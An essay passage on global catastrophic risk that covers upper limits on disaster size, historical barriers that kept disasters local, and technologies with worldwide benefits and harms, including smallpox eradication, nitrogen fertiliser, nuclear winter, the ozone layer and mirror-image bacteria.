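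Harm can come from the scale of human activity rather than from any particular discovery. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a much more severe form of global warming, in which huge numbers of people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an economy run by advanced AI in which the risk of extinction at any moment rises with the logarithm of consumption. Every doubling of consumption therefore adds the same amount of risk, whether or not anyone invents anything.

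Jones's model therefore gives a good reason to expect the deadliest known recipe to become deadlier as knowledge grows. It does not show how fast, because nobody knows the shape of the tail or how well people filter what they look for.

### Which changes the argument needs

A total catastrophe can become possible only if the upper limit on harm rises to include everyone. More events and heavier tails cannot raise that limit on their own, and only bring the worst event closer to it.

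Common-cause failure is a borderline case because the ruin of all 100 independent regions in one year was never strictly impossible, though its chance of 10^−200 was effectively zero. Linking the regions turns it into a serious risk without making any weapon stronger. A total catastrophe can therefore become possible in practice either through a cause powerful enough to strike everyone directly or through connections that make all the regions fail together.

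A possible event can still be very unlikely. With a limit of 8 billion deaths and one event a year, the imaginary hazard would kill more than 80 million people about once every 700,000 years. If the index also fell to 1.0 and there were ten events a year, it would do so about once every 800 years. The argument depends only on the higher limit, but the other changes also matter when deciding how much to worry.

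### Why past data cannot reveal a raised limit

If the imaginary hazard had a limit of 8 billion deaths instead of 10 million, only about one event in 32,000 would kill more than 10 million people. A record of 100 events would have a 0.3 percent chance of including even one such event and so revealing the higher limit. If a new technology raised the limit last year, even a long record of earlier events could not reveal the change.

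The largest possible event is hard to estimate even for earthquakes, which should be an easier case because their natural limit presumably doesn't change and the records are good. In *New Approach to the Characterization of Mmax and of the Tail*, Pisarenko, Sornette and colleagues tried to estimate the largest possible magnitude from 3,975 earthquakes between 1977 and late 2004. They divided the period into equal windows, took the strongest earthquake in each, and fitted a curve with an upper limit. The estimated limit was 8.86 with 200-day windows and 14.5 with 12-day windows. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the higher estimate represents nearly 300 million times as much energy as the lower one. The researchers had deliberately ended the record just before the Sumatra earthquake of December 2004, whose magnitude of 9.0 exceeded the lower estimate.

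They concluded that estimates of the maximum are too unstable to be useful, and preferred to estimate the chance that the strongest earthquake in a given period exceeds a given size. Estimates of the maximum also tend to be too low. *General theory of the modified Gutenberg-Richter law for large seismic moments* explains that until a great earthquake happens, the record can suggest a limit below the true one.

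The same problem arises with a man-made hazard, the earthquakes caused by gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen. Engineers and insurers want to know how strong these earthquakes could become. *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues, 2017) gives upper confidence bounds as well as best estimates, because the best estimates are so uncertain. Despite heavy investment in the monitoring network, *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error* (2026) still studies the upper tail of the Groningen earthquakes.

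Sometimes the data cannot show whether an event's size has a limit. Thomas, Lemaitre and colleagues (2016), in *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health*, fitted a curve to deaths from pneumonia and influenza in the worst eight-week period of each of 32 years in France. In their method, a positive shape parameter means a heavy tail, zero means a lighter one, and a negative value means a tail with an upper limit. Their estimate was 0.004, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.36 to 0.37, so all three were possible. They also assumed that the underlying process stayed the same throughout, but a new technology changes that process. They warn that the method cannot predict events that differ in nature from those on record, such as a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu.

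Any confidence about an upper limit therefore has to come from understanding how the hazard works, and that understanding can be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that a calculated probability is the probability of the outcome given that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The Castle Bravo scientists calculated a range for the bomb's yield, and the actual yield was almost twice the top of that range. Suppose an expert shows that the imaginary hazard cannot kill more than 10 million people, but there is a 1 percent chance that the proof is flawed. If the original curve applies when the proof is flawed, the overall chance that an event kills more than 80 million is about 1.4 in 100 million rather than zero, entirely because the expert might be wrong.

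## Why earlier disasters stayed local

Before the 20th century, no human-caused disaster ruined the whole world. That record alone doesn't prove that a worldwide disaster was impossible, because a rare event may not have happened yet. But several barriers held disasters back. Weapons relied on muscle and chemical energy, most communities grew their own food, travel was slow, and few people met anyone from far away. Some of these barriers made a worldwide disaster practically impossible, while others only made it slow or unlikely.

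### Weapons and food

A soldier with a sword has to come within reach of every victim. A labourer does roughly 2.5 million joules of work in a day, about the energy in 600 grams of TNT, so an army of 100,000 could deliver the equivalent of 60 tons of TNT a day. At that rate, it would need almost 700 years to match the energy of the Castle Bravo bomb.

Energy is only a rough guide to deaths, because killing someone with a blade takes very little of it. Armies were limited more by having to walk to their victims and feed themselves on the way. Explosives let gunners kill people they could not see, but each shell destroyed a small area, so ruining a large city took many shells and thousands of people to make, move and fire them. To destroy every country with such weapons, an attacker would have needed a large force in each one, and no state had that. Kemp (2025) points out in *Goliath's Curse*,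 a history of societal collapse, that large states used to shape how people and diseases spread over land but can now wage nuclear war across continents. The limits on weapons gave no protection against disease, because microbes multiply in their victims and can spread without an army.

When people grew their own food, a government could fall or trade could stop without starving people far away. Even at the height of the Roman Empire, about 90 percent of the population were rural farmers. When the western half broke up, the city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but Kemp thinks that a peasant in Spain may barely have noticed. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 could have grown up with coins, Latin and market towns and seen them all disappear by the time she was 60, while for an aristocrat in southern France in the same years, the main change was paying taxes to someone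 else.

Archaeologists often cannot tell whether the ordinary people who vanished from a city died or moved away, because people who move to the countryside leave few remains. A village that grew its own food had little else to eat when its harvest failed, but its famine did not leave distant villages short of food. Today more than half of humanity lives in cities, and wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. A worldwide failure of any one of those crops would hurt people almost everywhere.

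### The Black Death

Slow travel and scarce long-distance contact both hindered the spread of disease, and the Black Death can help show which mattered more. The plague travelled west along the Silk Road to the eastern Mediterranean, and trading ships then took it to Europe. From 1347 it moved north across the continent, reaching France and Austria in 1348, Germany in 1349, and Scandinavia and Russia by 1350. It killed between a third and two-thirds of Europeans, according to *Epidemics in modern economies* (Heinrich, 2021).

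Marvel, Martin and colleagues (2013), in *The small-world effect is a modern phenomenon*, put the speed of the plague's front at about 800 kilometres a year, or roughly 2 kilometres a day. Victims stayed infectious for about four days, and in that time a rider could cover 160 kilometres. Even a person on foot could travel about ten times as fast as the disease. The plague therefore moved slowly because very few infected people went far, not because travel was slow.

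The mathematical argument for this is based on a model in which people are spread evenly over a plane, and the rate of infectious contact between any two people depends only on the distance between them. In this model, an epidemic can advance as a steady wave only if the contact rate falls at least exponentially with distance. An exponential decline divides the rate by the same number with each additional kilometer.

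Suppose contact between people becomes ten times rarer with every extra 50 kilometres between them. People 500 kilometres apart then have a billionth as much contact as people 50 kilometres apart, and people 1,000 kilometres apart have practically none. Now suppose contact follows a power law, the pattern behind the Pareto distribution, and becomes eight times rarer each time the distance doubles. Compared with contact at 50 kilometres, there is then a thousandth as much at 500 kilometres and an eight-thousandth as much at 1,000.

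The proof starts with a front that moves steadily. Ahead of such a front, the share of people already infected must shrink exponentially with distance. But everyone behind the front has some contact with people far ahead. If contact thinned out more slowly than exponentially, it would infect more people in distant places than a steady front allows. Each early case would start another outbreak, and the wave would break up into scattered patches. Marvel and colleagues illustrated this with two simulations that had the same population density and the same average chance of transmission. When contact fell exponentially with distance, the disease spread as a widening circle. When it followed a power law, new outbreaks appeared far from the centre and there was no clear edge.

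When long-distance contact is rare, the chains of acquaintances that link people are also longer. In a "small world" network, the number of steps between two typical people grows no faster than the logarithm of the population. If the population rises from 10,000 to 100 million and nothing else changes, the chain at most doubles. If contact falls exponentially with distance, the number of steps grows at least as fast as √n/log n, where n is the population, and the same increase makes the chain about 50 times as long. The plague's steady front suggests that long trips, such as those along the Silk Road or by imperial couriers, were too rare to create a small world, although a tiny share of such trips would have been enough.

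The model leaves out recovery, death and the clustering of people in towns. Real victims were infectious so briefly that no single rider could carry the plague much beyond 160 kilometres, and that limit alone might have produced a wave. But such a wave could have moved much faster than 2 kilometres a day, so Marvel and colleagues doubt that the limit matters. It is also uncertain how smooth the front was, because their map of it comes from a history textbook and ships had already carried the plague long distances between Mediterranean ports. The result probably describes inland Europe better than its coasts.

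The lengths of people's trips today have a heavy tail, following a power law from tens to thousands of kilometres, and new strains of influenza appear in distant places almost simultaneously. On 30 December 2019 a doctor in Wuhan warned colleagues about a new coronavirus. Heinrich recounts that 75 days later hundreds of scientists in Britain were warning that the disease would overwhelm the country's intensive-care wards. The Black Death advanced about 165 kilometres in the same length of time.

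This change began before air travel. Marvel and colleagues suggest that the largest shift came in the 19th century, with cheap railways and passenger liners. Around 1900, steamships carried plague to every inhabited continent. Heinrich mentions two epidemiologists' claim that mobility's effect on pandemics has not changed much since 1918.

Even an epidemic that spreads at only 800 kilometres a year could travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the Earth, in 25 years. Scarce contact between places delayed the plague and gave some of them time to shut their gates. Quarantine is at least 3,350 years old, since a letter of that age quotes the ruler of Byblos refusing entry to men from a city with pestilence, but it was often hard to enforce. The Americas escaped the Black Death because no regular traffic crossed the ocean to reach them.

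### Societies that fell alone

The Wilson Center (2004) published an address in which the geographer Jared Diamond used Easter Island as an example of a collapse that harmed nobody else. In his account, a society of 15,000 people cut down all its trees and, around 1680, fell into war and cannibalism without anyone elsewhere knowing. Diamond said that today "no society can collapse without affecting other societies".

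Easter Island's population probably never collapsed. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota et al., 2024) reports the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains were held in two museum collections. A population crash leaves traces in the DNA of later generations because they descend from fewer people. The genomes indicate that the population was small around the time Polynesians settled the island in the 13th century, and then grew steadily.

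The researchers also simulated histories with and without a crash in the 1600s. The history that best fit the genomes had no crash. Histories in which only 10 to 50 percent of the people survived did not fit, and that range includes the 10 to 20 percent implied by the collapse theory. A milder decline remains possible. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* also found no collapse before Europeans arrived in any of the models it fitted to radiocarbon dates from the island, although it could not confidently tell the models apart.

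Diamond also cited the island's population of 111 in the 1870s as part of its ecological ruin. But according to Moreno-Mayar and colleagues, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders in the 1860s, and smallpox then reduced the population to about 110. The island also hadn't always been cut off. About a tenth of the ancient islanders' DNA came from Native Americans, whom their ancestors met between about 1250 and 1430.

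Diamond's point holds only as a hypothetical. If Easter Island's society had collapsed before Europeans arrived in 1722, hardly anyone elsewhere would have noticed. But the nearest inhabited island is more than 1,900 kilometres away, so we can infer little from this about larger societies with neighbours. Ships brought the island's actual catastrophe after its isolation had ended.

Kemp makes a similar complaint about Diamond's book *Collapse*, because most of its historical cases are small, isolated communities. Kemp looks at larger ones. Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids near the Mississippi, had 10,000 to 15,000 people around 1050 to 1100. It later lost half its population within fifty years, and a little over a century after that, the site and the land for hundreds of kilometres to the south-east were empty. At their peaks, the Roman Empire and Han China each ruled 60 to 70 million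 people, but neither empire's fall brought down the other. The Han dynasty ended in 220, while the Western Roman Empire kept an emperor until 476 and the eastern half lasted about a thousand years longer.

The Late Bronze Age offers a better comparison with the present, because its states depended on one another. Trade and politics linked Egypt, Greece, Crete, Assyria and Babylonia, and from about 1200 BCE the whole network collapsed in less than a century. The Greeks lost Linear B, their script, as The Tyee (2025) notes in a review of Kemp's book. But the damage did not spread beyond the linked societies. In roughly the same period, diviners at the Shang court in northern China, outside the network, were producing the oldest large body of Chinese writing.

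Scoop quotes Kemp as saying that past collapses were regional and often good for most people, whereas a collapse today "would be global and disastrous for all". Kemp's own example of Somalia is an exception. The Somali state collapsed in 1991, but the rest of the world did not. A decade later, Kemp reports, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30 percent and infant mortality by 24 percent, and most measures of welfare had improved even relative to neighbouring countries. Diamond may be right that every collapse now affects other societies, for instance through refugees, but those effects need not make the other societies collapse too. A worldwide collapse would have to start with something on which most countries depend.

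Even a worldwide collapse might not be permanent. In his chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (Routledge), Haydn Belfield thinks a collapse is unlikely to cause extinction or prevent recovery forever, but he does not rule out either. Past recoveries only partly support this view, because survivors of a regional collapse had neighbours to draw on. The Greeks, for example, regained writing by adapting the Phoenician alphabet.

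### Disasters that crossed the barriers

European ships brought epidemics to the Americas that killed about 90 percent of the indigenous population, according to an estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. This disaster spread across two continents and began more than four centuries before the atomic bomb, but it still depended on technology, because it could not have happened until ships regularly crossed the Atlantic. Isolation had protected people in the Americas from these diseases for thousands of years but had also left them without immunity. The same epidemics did not devastate Europe, whose people had long lived with the diseases, and Europeans took much of the land in the Americas.

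The influenza of 1918 came closer to reaching everyone, even though hardly anyone travelled by air, yet it killed only 1 to 5 percent of humanity. By then few people were isolated enough to be protected, and most survived because the virus killed only a small share of those it infected. It is harder to argue that this disaster could not have been worse. A much deadlier virus might have spread less well, since people would have tried harder to avoid it and its victims might have died before they could travel. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of human extinction, because it would have to reach nearly everyone and kill nearly everyone it reached. Even so, his review groups natural pandemics with the threats linked to human activity, because their spread depends so much on how people interact.

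Asteroids and volcanoes can harm the whole world without any human links. A ten-kilometre asteroid is the leading explanation for the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Flood basalts, huge lava flows that last for hundreds of thousands of years, probably contributed to three of the five largest mass extinctions. Dust and sulphur from such events can block sunlight worldwide. The claim that disasters used to stay local therefore applies only to those that people cause or spread.

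### A limit on natural extinction risk

The length of time that humans have survived limits how high the natural risk of extinction can plausibly be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant yearly extinction risk, μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million if the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, and one in ten if it were 1 in 87,000. Yearly risks above 1 in 14,000 are therefore almost impossible to reconcile with the fossil record. The table gives the corresponding limits for longer records.

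| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk at which survival had a one-in-ten chance | Yearly risk at which survival had a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

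The one-in-ten limits are only modest evidence. A risk above them would make such long survival surprising, but this does not mean that the true risk is 90 percent likely to be lower. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 amounts to about 1 in 870 per century.

Known hazards mostly fit within these limits. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike about once in 6 million years. The fit is less clear for volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres. An older estimate puts them 1.1 million years apart, but a newer one puts them only 17,000 years apart, which would be close to the 1-in-14,000 limit if every such eruption killed everyone. Evidently they do not, since communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, the most severe of the past 2 million years. Most great ape species show no population crash at that time either.

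However, the long record might reflect luck, because if humanity had died out early, nobody would be here to date the fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by adding a second event to the model, the moment when humans become able to study their own past. In the simplest version, that moment is equally likely to come in any year. Suppose a species like ours typically dies out within 1,000 years but would need a million years, on average, to develop science. Nearly all such species would vanish without ever studying their past. The few exceptions would have developed science after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a short record. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence that the risk is low. In this version, the correction raises the one-in-ten limit from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000.

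This reasoning fails if science can't arise early. If science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, any species with science will have survived at least that long, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed schedule implausible. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This difference shows that the timing of cultural development could vary by more than 100,000 years, though not that science could have arisen that much sooner.

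Extinction rates in other species provide a check that depends less on whether humans have been lucky. The highest fossil-based estimate for a typical mammal species is a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000, well within the limits inferred from how long *Homo sapiens* has survived.

The limits apply only to extinction, so they do not rule out a natural disaster that kills half of humanity. They also cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Modern travel could spread a natural disease that would once have stayed local, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a similar warning from another researcher, Baum, that the figure of 1 in 870,000 does not account for how old hazards might interact with weaknesses in modern civilisation.

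Humanity's 200,000-year survival can't be used to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose for illustration, that crisis alone carried an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest yearly limit on natural risk in the table. Nobody knows the true share, but even if it were one in ten thousand, the risk in 1962 would have been at least 1 in 30,000, still above the one-in-ten limit of 1 in 87,000.

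## Technologies whose benefits and harms have reached the whole world

The barriers that kept disasters local also kept benefits local. By the 16th century, doctors in China were protecting people from smallpox by giving them a mild case, but the practice didn't reach England until 1721. In the 20th century, both the best and the worst effects of technology began to reach people everywhere.

### The eradication of smallpox

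The main form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. Historians estimate that smallpox killed around 300 million people in the 20th century. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that cowpox, a mild disease, protected people against it, and by the 1960s vaccination had eliminated smallpox from the rich countries. It was still endemic in 31 other countries when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its final campaign in 1967. The official history, *Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), estimates that 10 to 15 million people caught the disease that year. This estimate is rough, because governments had reported only about 132,000 cases.

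Where nobody was immune, each person with smallpox infected about five others. Once more than four in five people were immune, each case caused fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak shrank. Vaccinating that many people was very hard in poor and crowded countries, so the eradication campaign came to rely on finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it. This worked because smallpox infected no animals and caused an unmistakable rash. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977.

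The campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million. If smallpox had kept killing 2 million people a year, a common estimate for 1967, it would have killed more than 90 million since 1980. The number of lives saved could be smaller, because vaccination would have kept spreading without the campaign, or larger, because the world's population has nearly doubled.

The eradication of smallpox protects everyone, including people who refused the vaccine and people not yet born. But because countries then stopped routine vaccination, most people alive today have no immunity. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the virus.

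### Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser

Crops need nitrogen, but they cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. For most of history farmers depended on manure and on plants such as beans, whose roots house bacteria that convert the gas into a form crops can use. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia, one such form, by forcing nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst at high pressure. Carl Bosch and colleagues at the chemical company BASF turned this into an industrial process and opened a factory in 1913. They tested thousands of candidate catalysts, so their work is a fair example of invention as a search through recipes.

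Erisman, Sutton and colleagues (2008) estimate in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* that synthetic nitrogen fed 48 percent of humanity in 2008, or about 3.2 billion people. Vaclav Smil, a geographer who wrote a history of ammonia synthesis, had earlier put the share at about 40 percent. Such estimates compare today's harvests with what the same land would yield without synthetic nitrogen. If the ammonia factories closed for good but people had time to adjust, they would eat less meat, waste less food or plough more land, so fewer than 48 percent would starve. Many of the 3.2 billion would never have been born without the extra food, so the process did not save that many people from death.

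Ammonia is a raw material for explosives as well as fertilizer. When Britain's blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, new ammonia factories let Germany keep making shells. The benefit and the harm depended on almost exactly the same capability.

### Vaccines

WHO's programme of routine childhood vaccination reached fewer than 5 percent of the world's infants when it began in 1974. Shattock and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet*, estimated that vaccines against 14 diseases saved 154 million lives over the next 50 years, 146 million of them children under five. The measles vaccine accounts for about 94 million. The estimate excludes smallpox and Covid-19, so the total for all vaccines is higher.

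The researchers modelled deaths with the vaccinations that took place and again with none, and took the difference. Deaths without vaccination could not be observed, and the result depends heavily on how deadly measles would have been as living standards rose, because measles kills malnourished children far more often than well-fed ones. An error of tens of millions of deaths is quite possible, but vaccination would still be among the largest benefits any technology has brought. By the same estimate, vaccination accounts for about 40 percent of the fall in infant mortality worldwide.

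### Whether great benefits need more cooperation than great harms

These benefits all came gradually. Vaccination saved about 3 million lives a year on average, and 184 years passed between Jenner's experiment and WHO's declaration that smallpox was gone. Eradication is still a rare event, since people have eradicated only one other disease, the cattle plague rinderpest. Haber's discovery comes closest to a single extreme beneficial event, but it had only a modest effect on the food supply until farmers adopted synthetic fertiliser on a large scale after the Second World War.

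Eradicating a disease requires every country to eliminate it. Suppose each of the 31 countries with endemic smallpox had a 95 percent chance of eliminating it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeeded would be only about 20 percent. The same calculation applies to a harm that can spread worldwide from a single country. If each of 31 countries independently had a 5 percent chance of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 80 percent.

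This comparison makes benefits look more fragile than they are, because a country that fails to eradicate a disease can try again, whereas a single irreversible disaster does permanent harm. The campaign against polio missed its original target date of 2000, and the virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, but by then cases had fallen by more than 99 percent.

Cooperation also matters less for some benefits than for others. Fertiliser spread without any treaty or worldwide campaign because farmers could see that it paid. Some harms take a great deal of cooperation to prepare. The project that built the first atomic bombs employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Benefits and harms differ more clearly in whether the people affected have to take part. Parents have to bring their children to be vaccinated and farmers have to buy fertiliser, but a harm can reach people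 who have no part in it and would avoid it if they could.

### Nuclear war and the world's food

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima destroyed about 13 square kilometres and killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. The area that a nuclear weapon destroys grows more slowly than its energy, roughly as the two-thirds power. By that rule, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each would destroy about 200,000 square kilometres if the areas they destroyed did not overlap. That is slightly less than the area of Great Britain, so blast and fire alone would leave more than 99 percent of the world's land untouched.

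In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires started by a nuclear war might darken the sky across much of the northern hemisphere. Large urban fires could lift soot to near the top of the lower atmosphere. Sunlight would then heat the black soot and the air around it, and both would rise into the stratosphere. Rain forms below the stratosphere, so it could not wash the soot out. Winds would spread the soot around the world within weeks, and it would block sunlight for years. The surface would cool, rainfall would decline and growing seasons would shorten, even in countries far from the fighting.

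Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, modelled how this chain would affect the food supply. They simulated the climate with different amounts of soot, used the results to calculate harvests and fish catches, and worked out how many people each country could still feed. The smaller wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the largest is between Russia and the United States with its allies.

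| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row, famine kills many more people than the weapons do. Most of the victims would live in countries that took no part in the war.

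The last column assumes that international trade in food stops, farmers do not switch to hardier crops, and each country gives some of its people enough food to live on and the rest none. Trade or adaptation would lower the toll, but the calculation also omits fallout, damage to the ozone layer, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would raise it.

The amount of soot is a deeper uncertainty. It depends on how much of each city burns, how much of the burned material becomes soot and how much of the soot reaches the stratosphere. These factors multiply, so if each were half of what the modellers assume, the war modelled as producing 47 million tonnes of soot would produce about 6 million, and the number of people without food would fall from 2.5 billion to perhaps 300 million.

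Researchers disagree by at least that much. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a fire in a modern suburb and found that little of the soot rose high enough to stay in the air for long. Xia's co-author Alan Robock and others replied that the chosen suburb held too little fuel to represent the dense cities of South Asia. In 2020 a group at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that either a little or a lot of the soot could rise that high, depending mainly on how much fuel there was.

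Evidence from real fires is mixed. In 2017 smoke from wildfires in western Canada rose from 12 to 23 kilometres over two months as the sun heated it. The theory predicts this rise, but the amount of smoke was tiny compared with any row of the table. In 1991 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across South Asia, but most of it stayed low and soon washed out. Oil wells are a poor model for burning cities, but the episode shows that even a large amount of smoke won't have such widespread effects unless it rises.

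The most thorough recent assessment is *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government. Its committee reviewed each step from the choice of targets to the response of societies, and found important gaps in the data and models. It did not estimate a death toll, and called instead for coordinated comparisons between models. The UN General Assembly has set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027.

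Nuclear weapons have therefore raised the upper limit on harm far beyond the destruction of the cities they can hit, but nobody can say with confidence whether a given war would starve millions or billions of people. Even in the worst case in the table, more than a billion people survive.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were popular because they seemed harmless. Early refrigerators used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which sometimes leaked and killed people. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, as their inventor, Thomas Midgley, demonstrated in 1930 by inhaling one and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers went on to use them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

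CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They last for decades, mix through the air of the whole planet and drift up to the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens next. Strong ultraviolet light splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle:

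Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a harmless compound. Ozone shields life from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and harms crops.

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Most CFC emissions came from the northern hemisphere, but the worst ozone loss was over Antarctica, where CFCs were hardly used. The loss was also greater than anyone had predicted, because the models had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds. These reactions release far more chlorine in a form that destroys ozone.

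Bromine destroys about 60 times as much ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Crutzen said that if the chemical industry had built its products around bromine instead of chlorine, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew how to find the cause. He concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky", because nobody had thought about the effects of either element on the atmosphere before 1974.

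It is hard to say how close the world came to disaster. Bromine is much scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, so industry had good reason to choose chlorine. Luck may therefore have played a smaller part than Crutzen implied. But manufacturers did sell bromine compounds for fire extinguishers, and concern for ozone did not influence which element they chose.

Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later banned them. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and production of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99 percent. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

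In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) modelled a world without the treaty, assuming that production of these chemicals grew by 3 percent a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern summers. Young and colleagues (2021), in *Nature*, estimated that the extra radiation would also have damaged plants, leaving 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon in plants and soil by the end of the century and adding to global warming.

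The harm would have depended heavily on how fast CFC production grew. Growth of 3 percent a year from 1987 to 2065 would have raised production tenfold, whereas growth of 1 percent would only have doubled it. People would surely have acted as the damage mounted, though CFCs already in the air would have gone on destroying ozone for decades. The modelled world is therefore an estimate of how far the harm could have gone, not a forecast. The harm would have reached the whole world, but its severity is much less certain, and nothing in these studies implies that people could not have survived.

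The treaty also weakens the idea that preventing harm is easier than spreading benefit. It needed nearly universal cooperation, as eradicating smallpox did, and one region can still undermine it. After 2012, monitoring stations detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and researchers traced about half or more of the rise to eastern China. The emissions later fell back. Synthetic fertiliser also does some damage to the ozone layer. Soil microbes turn some of its nitrogen into nitrous oxide, which the treaty does not control and which is now the most important ozone-destroying gas that people emit.

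### Mirror-image bacteria

People used CFCs for more than 40 years before discovering the danger, whereas scientists are trying to judge how dangerous mirror-image bacteria would be before anyone has made them. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, nobody has reported a mirror organism that can reproduce.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) explains that evolution works in small steps and could not reverse them all at once, so such an organism could come only from a laboratory. Humans have survived natural hazards for 200,000 years, but that record therefore gives no reassurance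 about mirror bacteria.

Scientists first warned of the danger of mirror life in 1992, but the idea still attracted enthusiasm and funding. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting, high-risk projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were a leading candidate, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. That year the foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, to design, build and "safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025).

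The 2024 warning in *Science* came from 38 researchers in ten countries. Some had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most were sceptical of the danger at first. Living things recognise one another largely by the shape of their molecules. An immune system detects bacteria partly through molecules that fit theirs, as a right-hand glove fits a right hand, and a reversed molecule may not fit. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted the processing that normally alerts the immune system, and have not reliably triggered antibodies. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy body usually clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host.

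The same mismatch might protect mirror bacteria outside the body. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using much of the food that living things produce, but Adamala and colleagues argue that many places have enough nutrients without handedness for them to grow. Bacteria from a single release could then spread through soil, water and animals without further human help, and infect crops and wildlife as well as people.

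Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out that mirror bacteria would cause deadly infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans, but they give no probability. They are more confident that people could not undo the harm. Treatments and resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem. John Glass, one of the 38, told *Scientific American* ("Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn") that none of them had thought of a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, because the safeguards could fail or someone could remove them.

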